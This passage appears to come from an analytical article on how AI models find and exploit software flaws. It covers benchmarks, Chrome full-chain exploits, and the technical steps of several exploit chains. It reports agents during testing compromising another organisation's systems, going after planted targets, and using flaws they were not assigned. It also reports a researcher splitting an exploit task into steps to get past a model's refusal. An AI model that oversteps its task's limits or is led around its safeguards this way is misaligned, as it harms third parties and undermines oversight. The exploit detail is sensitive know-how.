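The model did succeed when it started from an ordinary account on the same machine. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen exploits that combined two, three or four flaws for local privilege escalation. One exploit used the first flaw to bypass KASLR, a second to read an important kernel data structure, and a third, a use-after-free, to write to freed memory. It placed a useful object in that memory before the write, which gave the user root access. Most of the flaws were unpatched or only recently patched in April, so outsiders knew little about them beyond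 this outline.

Carlini and colleagues published detailed accounts of two other Linux exploits, for n-days that developers had fixed more than a year earlier. The model had received a list of 100 known flaws, picked 40 as potentially exploitable, and wrote successful exploits for more than half of those.

One of the published exploits started from a bug that a fuzzer had classified as an illegal read. As in the cases that SyzScope uncovered, the code then wrote to the same wrong location, so an attacker could change individual bits of kernel memory. Mythos Preview arranged memory so that one of those bits controlled whether a page was writable. The exploit could then alter the kernel's copy of a program that runs as root. The work took half a day and cost less than $1,000.

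Both published exploits need a network administration privilege that ordinary users lack on most hardened machines, so they do not meet the standard for a complete local attack set out earlier. Carlini and colleagues say some of their unpublished zero-day exploits need no special privileges. For a few of the known flaws, the model cited exploit write-ups that were already public, so its success on known flaws may sometimes reflect memory as well as skill.

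### A browser chain that outsiders could not check

Anthropic's strongest claim concerns browser exploits. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major browser, and that one exploit combined four flaws to escape both the renderer and operating system sandboxes. They also describe a web page that would let an attacker write directly to the kernel of any visitor's machine. That attack was a full chain if it worked against a current browser with its default defences on, as their general statement implies.

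It is less clear how much of this the model did alone. For several browsers, it found the flaws, built read and write primitives and combined them into a larger attack without help. For one of these exploits, Carlini and colleagues then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity", adding a sandbox escape and a local privilege escalation. But in the same post, they also list a browser sandbox escape among the exploits that the model wrote autonomously. The post therefore supports the claim that people and the model built a full chain together, but leaves open whether the model could have built one by itself.

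In April, outsiders had almost nothing to check. Vendors had not fixed the browser flaws, so Anthropic named no browser or version and published hashes instead of technical details. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and making a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. If Anthropic releases an exploit that matches a hash, readers will know that it had that exploit in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the hash doesn't even show that the file has anything in it. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the vendor.

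Outside testers also gave an early version of Mythos Preview tasks that required escaping a sandbox. According to the system card, the model was very good at using known flaws and configuration mistakes, but found no new exploit in a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. This doesn't contradict the browser claim, because the card gives few details of that sandbox and it may have been quite unlike a browser's. The result is still a reason to want better evidence than a hash for the sandbox escapes.

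Several of the flaws Anthropic publicised never became working exploits that gave an attacker control. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, only let a remote attacker crash the machine. OpenBSD compared numbers in a way that failed when they were very far apart, so a number could seem both below one limit and above another. The kernel then tried to write to an address that did not exist. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg allowed a small illegal write that Anthropic thought would be hard to exploit. The model also found that a program inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) could corrupt memory on the real machine hosting it, but failed to turn this into a working exploit.

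### Mozilla's view of the Firefox finds

Mozilla could independently judge the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found in Firefox because its own engineers had to fix them. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of the model. Mozilla considered the model as capable as the world's best security researchers, but had not seen it find any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found.

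Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gave more detail in May. Mozilla had rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It generally rates flaws by symptoms such as a use-after-free, without building exploits to test the ratings, and assumes that a determined enough attacker could exploit any flaw with those symptoms. The 180 high-severity flaws are therefore very good evidence that the model could find and trigger serious bugs, but they don't show how many it could have exploited.

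Mozilla also used AI models to look for escapes from Firefox's process sandbox. The models could change Firefox's code as long as the changed code ran only in the sandboxed process, to simulate an attacker who had already taken over that process. In one flaw they found, the privileged process could treat a special numerical value sent from the sandboxed process as the address of an object in its own memory. In another, the sandboxed process could make the privileged process decode any image, which would help only an attacker who also knew of a flaw in the image decoder. Either flaw would be only one part of a full exploit chain.

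Some of Firefox's defences held. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by freezing the prototypes in the privileged process by default. It later saw in its logs that the AI had tried this route many times and that the frozen prototypes had stopped it. A defence like this can block a whole class of attacks, including those that start from undiscovered flaws.

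Mozilla's results also show how much the harness contributed. Mozilla built the harness on top of its existing fuzzing systems and began with Opus 4.6, which already found many unknown flaws that required complex reasoning about how Firefox's processes interact. When Mozilla switched to Mythos Preview, the same system got better at finding flaws, writing test cases and explaining the danger of each flaw.

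### Cheaper models find the same flaws

Several researchers argued that, with a good harness, ordinary models could find the same flaws as Mythos Preview. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested detected the FreeBSD flaw when given the relevant code. One used only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). Another small model worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

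Critics replied that AISLE had made the task much easier. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models received hints about where to look and what kind of bug to expect. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that the correct detection rate of 18 out of 18 came with a high false alarm rate of 12 out of 18. AISLE answered the first objection in *System Over Model*. Its new tool scanned whole codebases without anyone selecting the code, and still detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests with equally small models. It also found new FreeBSD bugs, which the project's maintainers confirmed.

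Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, described a similar effort on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. His harness, running Sonnet 4.6, identified the old flaw by reading the code but did not trigger it. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it crashed a real OpenBSD system. After he improved the harness, GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, found a previously unknown 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library. Investigating a codebase with Opus or Sonnet cost him $30 to $150.

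Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on its OpenBSD search, but comparing costs on that basis overstates the cheaper models' advantage. That total covers a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings, and the run that found the famous flaw cost under $50. Provos and AISLE also knew which flaws they hoped the models would find, at least in their replications. The new flaws they found are better evidence and, together with Mozilla's early success with Opus 4.6, make a convincing case that finding flaws of this kind did not require Mythos Preview.

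The evidence that models can build exploits is much weaker, because none of these replications produced a complete one. Provos came closest, guiding Opus 4.7, a stronger model than GLM 5.1, to controlled reads and writes outside a buffer in the library. When he asked for an exploit, the model refused, so he divided the work into seven steps. The model completed two of them, enough to show that an attacker could get past ASLR, and then declined to continue. Safety rules stopped that attempt, so it doesn't show whether the model could have finished.

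Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview worked on the same Firefox flaws in the same setting, but Opus 4.6 succeeded 0.8% of the time and Mythos Preview 72.4%, so a better harness can't explain the difference. Recognising the FreeBSD flaw is the part of that attack that AISLE's small models and Mythos Preview had in common.

The better challenge to Mythos Preview's lead comes from people who steered older models into producing exploits, as Calif did on FreeBSD. *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, by a researcher at the security company Hacktron, describes doing this with flaws that Google had already fixed. Claude Opus failed with 27 approaches over 22 sessions before it found a chain that worked. The researcher eventually stopped letting it choose targets, and called keeping it on course "exhausting". Claude Opus also failed to exploit a flaw that the researcher already knew how to exploit.

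## May and June 2026: tests that start from a known flaw

When a model finds a flaw but fails to exploit it, the reason is often unclear. The flaw may be impossible to exploit, or the model may have overlooked a better one nearby. In May 2026, two groups of researchers published tests in which every model gets the same known flaws and only has to write the exploits. If one model exploits a flaw and another doesn't, the second model's failure can't be due to not finding the flaw.

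The tests are ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, and ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues. They also left more room for higher scores than earlier tests had. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

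### ExploitBench: how far a model gets in V8

Lee and Brumley took 41 flaws that Google had already fixed in V8. For each one, the model gets V8's source code from just before the fix, a short description of the flaw, and the fix itself. It does not get an input that triggers the flaw, although many of the fixes include a test that helps in constructing one. V8 runs as a normal release build, with the V8 sandbox, ASLR and its other default defences on.

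The model has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a limit on time or money would have penalised models whose providers are slow or expensive.

A model can demonstrate up to 16 abilities, which Lee and Brumley group into five tiers, with tier 1 the highest. A program checks each ability. For example, to get credit for reading memory outside the V8 sandbox, a model must supply a function that does so. The checker places a random secret number outside the sandbox, passes its address to the function and compares the result with the secret. The function must pass three rounds, each with a different memory layout. Models submitted 429 programs with a guessed or previously leaked address written into them, and none earned credit.

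Each model made three attempts at each flaw. The table shows the number of flaws on which at least one attempt reached each level, for Mythos Preview and the three strongest public models.

| Tier | What the model had to do | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
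| 3 | Build a confined primitive, inside the V8 sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | Build a general primitive, outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Redirect the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Run its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lee and Brumley tested eight public models, for a total of 328 pairings of a model with a flaw. The model ran the faulty code in 322 pairings. It triggered the flaw in 135 of those, or about two in five, and built a confined primitive in 54 of the 135, again about two in five. In nearly all of those 54, the model got no further than the V8 sandbox, and it built a general primitive in only 2.

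Mythos Preview got past the V8 sandbox much more often. It built confined primitives for 35 flaws and advanced to a general primitive on 21 of them, or 60%. Lee and Brumley put this rate at about 100%, but their figure seems to cover only the 21 flaws on which it succeeded. Once it had a general primitive, it ran its own code on 18 of the 21 flaws, or 86%, so the sandbox was the largest obstacle for Mythos Preview too.

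In a second set of runs, the harness prompted the models to continue if they stopped early and to consolidate their progress as their turns ran out. In these runs, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws, including some it had not exploited before. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, combined the two sets for a total of 21 flaws out of 41.

GPT-5.5 was the only other model to get as far as running its own code, and sources differ on how many flaws it did so with. Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* gives one. Lee and Brumley's public leaderboard for 18 May gives two, as do Cheng and colleagues and Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works. The paper, dated 15 May, counts 19 successes across all models and settings, 18 by Mythos Preview and one by GPT-5.5, which was using OpenAI's own harness, Codex. GPT-5.5 succeeded on a flaw in V8's support for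 WebAssembly, in a run that cost $17.80. The leaderboard may have included later runs. Bugcrowd also states that GPT-5.5 got past the V8 sandbox about half the time, but in the paper it did so on only two flaws.

Lee and Brumley found that the public models' failed runs stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left, so a lack of turns does not fully explain the failures. A harness that added coaching raised the number of flaws for which GPT-5.5 built a confined primitive from 13 to 22, but did not get it past the V8 sandbox any more often. The same coaching cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

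The type of flaw mattered more. The public models did best on type confusions in WebAssembly, where the code is compact and the steps from the flaw to an exploit primitive are few and well documented. They struggled with flaws in V8's compilers, which require reasoning about several optimisation stages and when the engine compiles a function. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds.

One of Mythos Preview's exploits surprised Lee, an experienced V8 exploit writer. It worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee had privately discussed the same approach with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public description of the technique, so the model probably worked it out itself.

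Anthropic's part in the experiment is less clear than it should be. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied model credits but had no involvement in the measurements. This discrepancy is less worrying because the exploits were graded automatically rather than by a person.

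Even a perfect result would not show that a model can take over the whole browser, because the test leaves out Chrome's process sandbox. A model that reaches tier 1 has roughly the control an attacker would have over one browser tab.

### ExploitGym: browsers, kernels and ordinary programs

Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of software but did not grade partial progress. ExploitGym contains 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It has one attempt of up to two hours at each flaw, and must steal a secret that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. An AI judge then checks that the exploit used the given flaw.

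The main results are for software with its standard defences off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. Each pair of numbers in the table shows how many exploits worked with the defences off, then how many still worked with them on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
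| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, or 17%, but many of the others may be impossible to exploit. Across all the experiments, including longer runs by two of the models, the models exploited 239 different flaws between them. Mythos Preview therefore exploited about two-thirds of the flaws shown to be exploitable.

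The defences stopped most of the exploits. With them on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 kept 18%, and four of the seven models kept none. The exploits that still worked relied largely on known weaknesses in the defences, such as established ways out of the V8 sandbox. The QuickJS exploits in January also seldom needed a new idea to get past a mitigation.

One of GPT-5.4's exploits started from a five-line input that crashed a debug build of V8 but caused only an ordinary error message in the release build. GPT-5.4 worked out that the real cause was a wrong assumption in one of V8's compilers, changed the input so that the release build read out-of-bounds memory, and eventually ran its own code. A fuzzer had reported the flaw after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised an exploit. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences back on, the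 model could no longer run its own code.

In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of the 185 V8 flaws with defences on, compared with 18 of 41 in ExploitBench. One difference is that Lee and Brumley give the model the fix and allow three attempts in ExploitBench. They also took their flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, whereas ExploitGym includes many flaws reported by fuzzers, which tend to be less serious. The success rate in either test therefore depends on how the researchers chose the flaws as well as on the model's skill.

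The kernel results are harder to attribute to selection, because both leading models faced the same 193 flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of them and Mythos Preview exploited 12. With defences on, GPT-5.5 exploited 8 and Mythos Preview 3. Wang and colleagues consider success on the kernel an especially important sign of advanced ability. All the programs on a machine share the kernel's heap, so its layout is hard to predict, and many kernel flaws depend on timing. With such small numbers and one attempt each, GPT-5.5's lead could be partly luck. But the results show that Mythos Preview was not ahead on every test, and that by May a second company had a model that could write kernel exploits.

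The two models often exploited different flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 56 that no other model did, and GPT-5.5 exploited 26 that no other model did. An attacker with both could have exploited substantially more flaws than with either alone. When Mythos Preview had six hours instead of the standard two, it kept exploiting new flaws well after the two-hour mark, so results under the standard limit understate what it could do.

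Models sometimes stole the secret by exploiting a different flaw from the one they were given. Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 90 times, and Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes. Usually the model noticed a more useful flaw in nearby code while studying the original. Less often, it decided that the original could not be exploited and searched for another, occasionally by fuzzing. Some of these other flaws may have been publicly known, since the software was out of date. Even so, these cases show that finding flaws can be part of writing an exploit, and that a test that counts only the given flaw leaves out some of what a capable model would do in a real attack.

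When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default safety filters back on and gave GPT-5.5 an ordinary prompt, the filters blocked every attempt to write an exploit.

### From a patch to an exploit in Firefox and Windows

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how well Claude models could exploit n-days by working from the published fix, as real attackers do while many machines are still unpatched. They gave the models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel. The models had to use each fix to find an input that triggers the flaw, then build an exploit.

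In the Firefox test, the researchers removed the developers' tests from the fixes, so the models had less help than in ExploitBench. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and exploited 8. It built the first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The fixes were public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released them to users, which would have given an attacker ample time to build an exploit. As in Anthropic's earlier Firefox test, the exploits ran in the bare JavaScript engine without the browser's process sandbox.

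Windows is harder in one respect because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The models had to work from compiled programs and an automatic reconstruction of the code, which lacks most of the names and structure that help people read it. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws. For 8 of them, it built a complete local privilege escalation exploit that worked on a machine running Windows Server 2025. The exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

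The Windows tests came closest to a complete attack, because they targeted a whole operating system and the exploits had to get past its kernel mitigations. The flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. However, Microsoft had already fixed them, so the exploits would not have worked on an updated machine.

Microsoft's predictions were a poor guide to what Mythos Preview could do. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14, and one of its eight full exploits was for a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

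Xiao and colleagues recorded how many flaws a model triggered and how many it exploited, as did Lee and Brumley. The table compares the two counts for some of the stronger models. It leaves out ExploitBench's coached runs and the runs that used Codex.

| Test | Model | Flaws | Triggered | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 18 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 0 |
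| Firefox's JavaScript engine | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| Windows kernel | Claude Mythos Preview | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview triggered 86% of the flaws in the table, and the other models triggered 64% of theirs. The difference in exploitation was much larger. Mythos Preview exploited 34 of the 69 flaws it triggered, or about half, while the others exploited 2 of 77. Someone who had seen only the crashes would have badly underestimated Mythos Preview's lead in exploitation.

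Opus 4.8 came close to a full exploit on Windows. In several runs, it could read and write kernel memory and had found a way around KASLR, but it never combined these to take control of the machine. A model that gets this far may need only a small improvement to start producing full exploits.

### Newer models and the problem of memory

By September 2026, the best models had far surpassed the May results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. The score is the share of available abilities that a model demonstrates, so 100% implies that Astra ran its own code on all 41 flaws. The table gives this and other recent scores, and its last column covers a newer set of V8 flaws that OpenAI put together.

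| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | V8 flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78% | 28.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 ran its own code in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, half of them coached. In runs without coaching, it demonstrated an average of 11.8 of the 16 abilities, up from about 9.6 for Mythos Preview in May. It also succeeded in 98% of runs on Anthropic's older Firefox test, so that test no longer distinguishes between the strongest models. With Astra, the same is now true of ExploitBench.

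ExploitGym scores still leave room for improvement, but they are hard to compare over time. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-5.5 at 13.4% in May. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 25.95% for the same model and 39.5% for a version specialised for security work. Since the model had not changed, the difference between its two scores presumably came from a change in the testing method. Anthropic's recent runs also use a reduced set of 869 flaws. Astra's 42.4% is a good result, but it isn't safe to conclude from GPT-5.5's May score that Astra is three times as capable.

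A model can also reach an ExploitGym secret by attacking systems around the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an incident in which AI agents taking the test compromised another organisation's systems. OpenAI later built a version of the hardest tasks with tempting targets planted nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. These results are a reason to prefer scores from evaluators who check how a model got the secret, as Wang and colleagues do.

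Another Anthropic test suggests that two models can be equally good at finding flaws but differ widely in how often they exploit them. The models get no hint about where the flaws are. The test is a smaller version of the open-source test that Mythos Preview took in April, and it covers about 830 entry points into fully patched programs. Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7% of runs, and Opus 5 did so in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 gained complete control over the program's execution on 17 targets, and Opus 5 on only 4.

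Another weakness of the public tests is that a newer model's training data may describe the flaws. Exploits and detailed write-ups exist for many of the V8 flaws. ExploitBench's changing memory layouts stop a model from reusing an old address, but not from reproducing someone else's method. Lee and Brumley saw models use known techniques, much as a human exploit writer would, and they do not rule out that a model sometimes recalled more than the techniques.

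OpenAI had the same concern about Astra's perfect score, so it built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Memory could explain part of the fall from 100% and 78.5%, but there are other possible reasons. Nobody has established that all 20 flaws are exploitable, and V8's defences may have improved. The new score also appears to count only cases where a model ran its own code, whereas ExploitBench also gives credit for lower tiers.

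The results on the fresh flaws are still the better guide to what these models could do against a recent version of V8. They suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol could seldom exploit a flaw it was unlikely to have read about, and that Astra often could. In the same test, OpenAI gave Astra known flaws to work with, but Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain.

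## August to October 2026: complete attacks on current browsers

In March 2026, Anthropic reported on its Firefox experiments and wrote that Claude "isn't yet writing 'full-chain' exploits". A month later it described a full browser chain, but outsiders could not check it. The browser tests of May and June left out the process sandbox. Between August and October, XBOW and Anthropic built complete attacks on current versions of Chrome, and both gave outsiders much more to check. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, used a public OpenAI model, while Anthropic used an unreleased model of its own.

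### The three flaws in XBOW's chain

XBOW built its exploit chain between 2 and 7 August, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When someone opened a prepared web page in Chrome on Windows, Calculator started outside the browser, with no download or further click. Researchers often launch Calculator as a harmless demonstration that an attacker could have launched anything. Google paid XBOW $250,000. According to Dolan-Gavitt, the researcher who built the chain with the AI agents, this was the first full-chain reward under the rules of April 2026.

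The attack began with a flaw in Maglev, one of V8's compilers. Maglev produces fast code that relies on assumptions about the values it will handle. When an assumption fails, V8 returns to slower, more general code, but first it has to create some JavaScript objects that the fast code had treated only as loose values. V8 can store a fractional number in a small object of its own, called a box here. Maglev could put the same box into several of the new objects when each should have had its own, so changing the number in one object changed it in the others. Elsewhere, V8's compilers assume that the number in such a box never changes, and they reuse it as a constant. By breaking that assumption, XBOW's page gained a confined primitive, the ability to read and write throughout the four-gigabyte region that the V8 sandbox encloses.

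XBOW got out of that region through a flaw in Chrome's decoder for animated WebP images. The decoder stored an image's dimensions and kept using them after the image data had changed. Dolan-Gavitt explains that Blink, the part of Chrome that turns a site's code into a page, was relying on something the V8 sandbox deliberately does not guarantee. The flaw let XBOW write once to a memory location of its choice outside the V8 sandbox, but the attack was still inside the renderer process.

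XBOW escaped the process sandbox through a flaw in Crashpad, Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside that sandbox. Crashpad relies on a renderer staying frozen while it reads the renderer's memory. When one of these reads failed, Crashpad treated the failure as reliable information. XBOW used this error to overflow memory in Crashpad and run code there, where no sandbox confined it.

The chain went from one write in the renderer to code execution outside it, and seems to have skipped some of the usual steps, such as building a general primitive. Tests such as ExploitBench, which give credit for each ability separately, could underrate an exploit writer who finds a shortcut like this.

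The three flaws would have looked much less alarming if listed separately. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the V8 and Crashpad flaws are both rated high severity rather than critical. The image flaw helps most when an attacker already controls the memory inside the V8 sandbox. XBOW had to show, in a single run on a real browser, that each flaw gave an attacker enough control to exploit the next, which separate crash reports could not have shown.

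A chain also breaks as soon as developers fix one part of it. One version of XBOW's attack relied on a flaw that Google already knew about. The team had prepared backup routes and built the attack in stages that it could replace separately, so it swapped in another flaw. A large supply of discovered flaws therefore helps an attacker, provided that the flaws give the right kind of access.

### Six days of work, and the months before them

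XBOW split the work into several parallel efforts instead of asking one agent to produce the whole attack. One was a broad search for flaws, and others focused on corrupting V8's memory, escaping the V8 sandbox, escaping the renderer and joining the pieces together.

The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas, wrote proofs of concept and developed the stages of the exploit. XBOW's people chose the targets, gave the agents background information, challenged their results, redirected searches and decided which pieces to join. Dolan-Gavitt estimated from saved logs that the model charges came to roughly $40,000.

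The two accounts of this work differ slightly on what the agents produced. Dolan-Gavitt writes that they "developed exploit stages", while The Hacker News reports that they wrote "the first drafts of the exploit". If a skilled person rewrote those drafts extensively, the model deserves less of the credit.

The work XBOW began on 2 August built on earlier work. At a staff meeting in January, the company set itself the challenge of building a Chrome exploit chain, and its first chain took two months. By August the team knew the target well and had worked out how to organise the agents. The $40,000 covers only the final six days.

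Dolan-Gavitt writes that before language models, a Chrome full chain would have taken a team of four around six to nine months. That would be 24 to 36 person-months, compared with six days for one researcher with agents. The estimate is XBOW's own, and the company has a commercial interest in making the difference look large.

XBOW's time estimate may be too high for the best researchers. Esage (2026) describes spending several weeks full-time on Chrome earlier in the year, finding bugs in the renderer, the network service and the browser process, and writing exploits that had to deal with MiraclePtr and the V8 sandbox. The comparison is loose, because bugs at every level don't amount to a finished chain.

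XBOW's comparison with its own earlier work is more informative. The company went from two months to six days within the year. Some of that improvement must have come from practice, and there is no way to tell how much came from a better model.

Anyone could sign up to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but an anonymous customer might not be able to repeat the attack by asking it for a Chrome exploit chain. OpenAI designed the model's safeguards to constrain prohibited offensive use, and in the ExploitGym experiments, OpenAI's default filters had blocked every attempt by the earlier GPT-5.5 to write an exploit.

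### Anthropic's Chrome chain

On 27 October, Anthropic published *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), which describes five attacks built with "an unreleased, internal research model". The fifth attack is on the Linux kernel. The Chrome attack is a full chain that ran on a stock Mac. It opened Calculator within seconds of the page loading, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026).

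The chain used four flaws. The malicious page first corrupted memory in V8. A second flaw let the attack escape the V8 sandbox and take control of the renderer. The next step required addresses inside the privileged browser process, which ASLR hides. A race condition in CacheStorage, a feature that lets sites store files for later use, exposed them by letting the renderer read memory it should not have been able to reach. With those addresses, the model could exploit a use-after-free in FedCM, a feature for signing in to websites, and run code outside the process sandbox.

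XBOW's chain needed three flaws and Anthropic's needed four, mainly because XBOW's had no separate flaw for leaking addresses. The number of flaws in a chain is therefore a poor measure of how impressive it is. Anthropic's model had to do extra work to get past a mitigation that apparently mattered less on the route XBOW's agents had found.

The model's chain used four flaws, although some headlines gave the impression that it had chained 62 in Chrome. Sixty-two is the number of flaws that Anthropic had reported to Google and Google had fixed by Chrome 156, released on 20 October. All were rated high or critical, and 13 were sandbox escapes.

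Like the 19 browser flaws Big Sleep found in 2025, the 62 flaws are mainly evidence about discovery, though they are more serious on average. The 13 sandbox escapes add a little more evidence. Escapes were the scarcest part of the earlier evidence, since most published finds were in V8 and the graphics code. But Anthropic demonstrated only one route through all of Chrome's defences.

Google's release notes confirm some of the discoveries. In the notes for Chrome 155, Google credits "Xinyang Ge (Anthropic), assisted by Claude" with two critical use-after-frees, one of them in the code that handles moving between pages. Ge reported that flaw on 28 September, and Google released the fix eight days later. A third critical flaw with the same credit appears in the notes for Chrome 157, so it is probably not included in the 62.

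Outsiders can learn from these credits who reported a flaw, but little about what the model did. Some entries name only Xinyang Ge, without Anthropic or Claude, so counting credits would not give a reliable total. None of the three flaws credited to Claude is in CacheStorage or FedCM.

### Safari, Android and Windows

Anthropic's other three attacks had real consequences, but none let an attacker run code with full control of the machine. The Hacker News lists what each attack did, what it required and when the fix arrived.

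| Target | Outcome | What the attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safari | A website reads data from other sites where the user is signed in | One visit to a malicious page | iOS and iPadOS 26.5.2, 29 June |
| Android | Someone copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The phone itself and a USB connection | Google has fixed it, according to Anthropic |
| Windows | A server crashes, and stays down if the attacker repeats the attack | A server that accepts HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol | April 2026 |

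The Safari attack bypassed the protection that normally stops one website from reading another's data when the same person has both open. An attacker who does this could read a victim's email or see their bank account, which for many people would be as bad as losing control of the device. The attack is a full working exploit, but it shows little about whether the model could escape Safari's sandbox and take over an iPhone, because the attack required neither.

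Ticong (2026), in *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms*, identifies the Android phone as a Pixel 9. Getting past its lock screen defeats a protection that matters when a phone is stolen. This is very different from attacking a phone over the internet, because the attacker has the device and can connect to it directly. Copying files also gives an attacker less power over the phone than controlling its operating system.

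The Windows case is the weakest evidence of the ability to build full exploits, because crashing a server shows only that the model could reach a flaw and trigger it. The crash is still harmful if customers depend on the server, and an attacker can cause it over the network without an account. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in the spring had a similar effect. The report describes five "attack chains", but only the ones on Chrome and Linux end with the attacker's code running on the victim's machine.

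### What outsiders can check

XBOW's evidence is unusually good for a company describing its own success. Google fixed all three flaws, credited Dolan-Gavitt with two of them in its release notes, and paid the top reward for an attack that had to cross every boundary. 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), a Chinese version of XBOW's press release carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency, adds that Google's engineers reproduced the exploits. It also quotes Clint Gibler of OpenAI confirming that an XBOW researcher used OpenAI's models to find the flaws.

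The press release mistakenly assigns CVE-2026-85045 to the image flaw. Google and Dolan-Gavitt both give that number to the V8 flaw, and The Hacker News could not confirm a public identifier for the image flaw.

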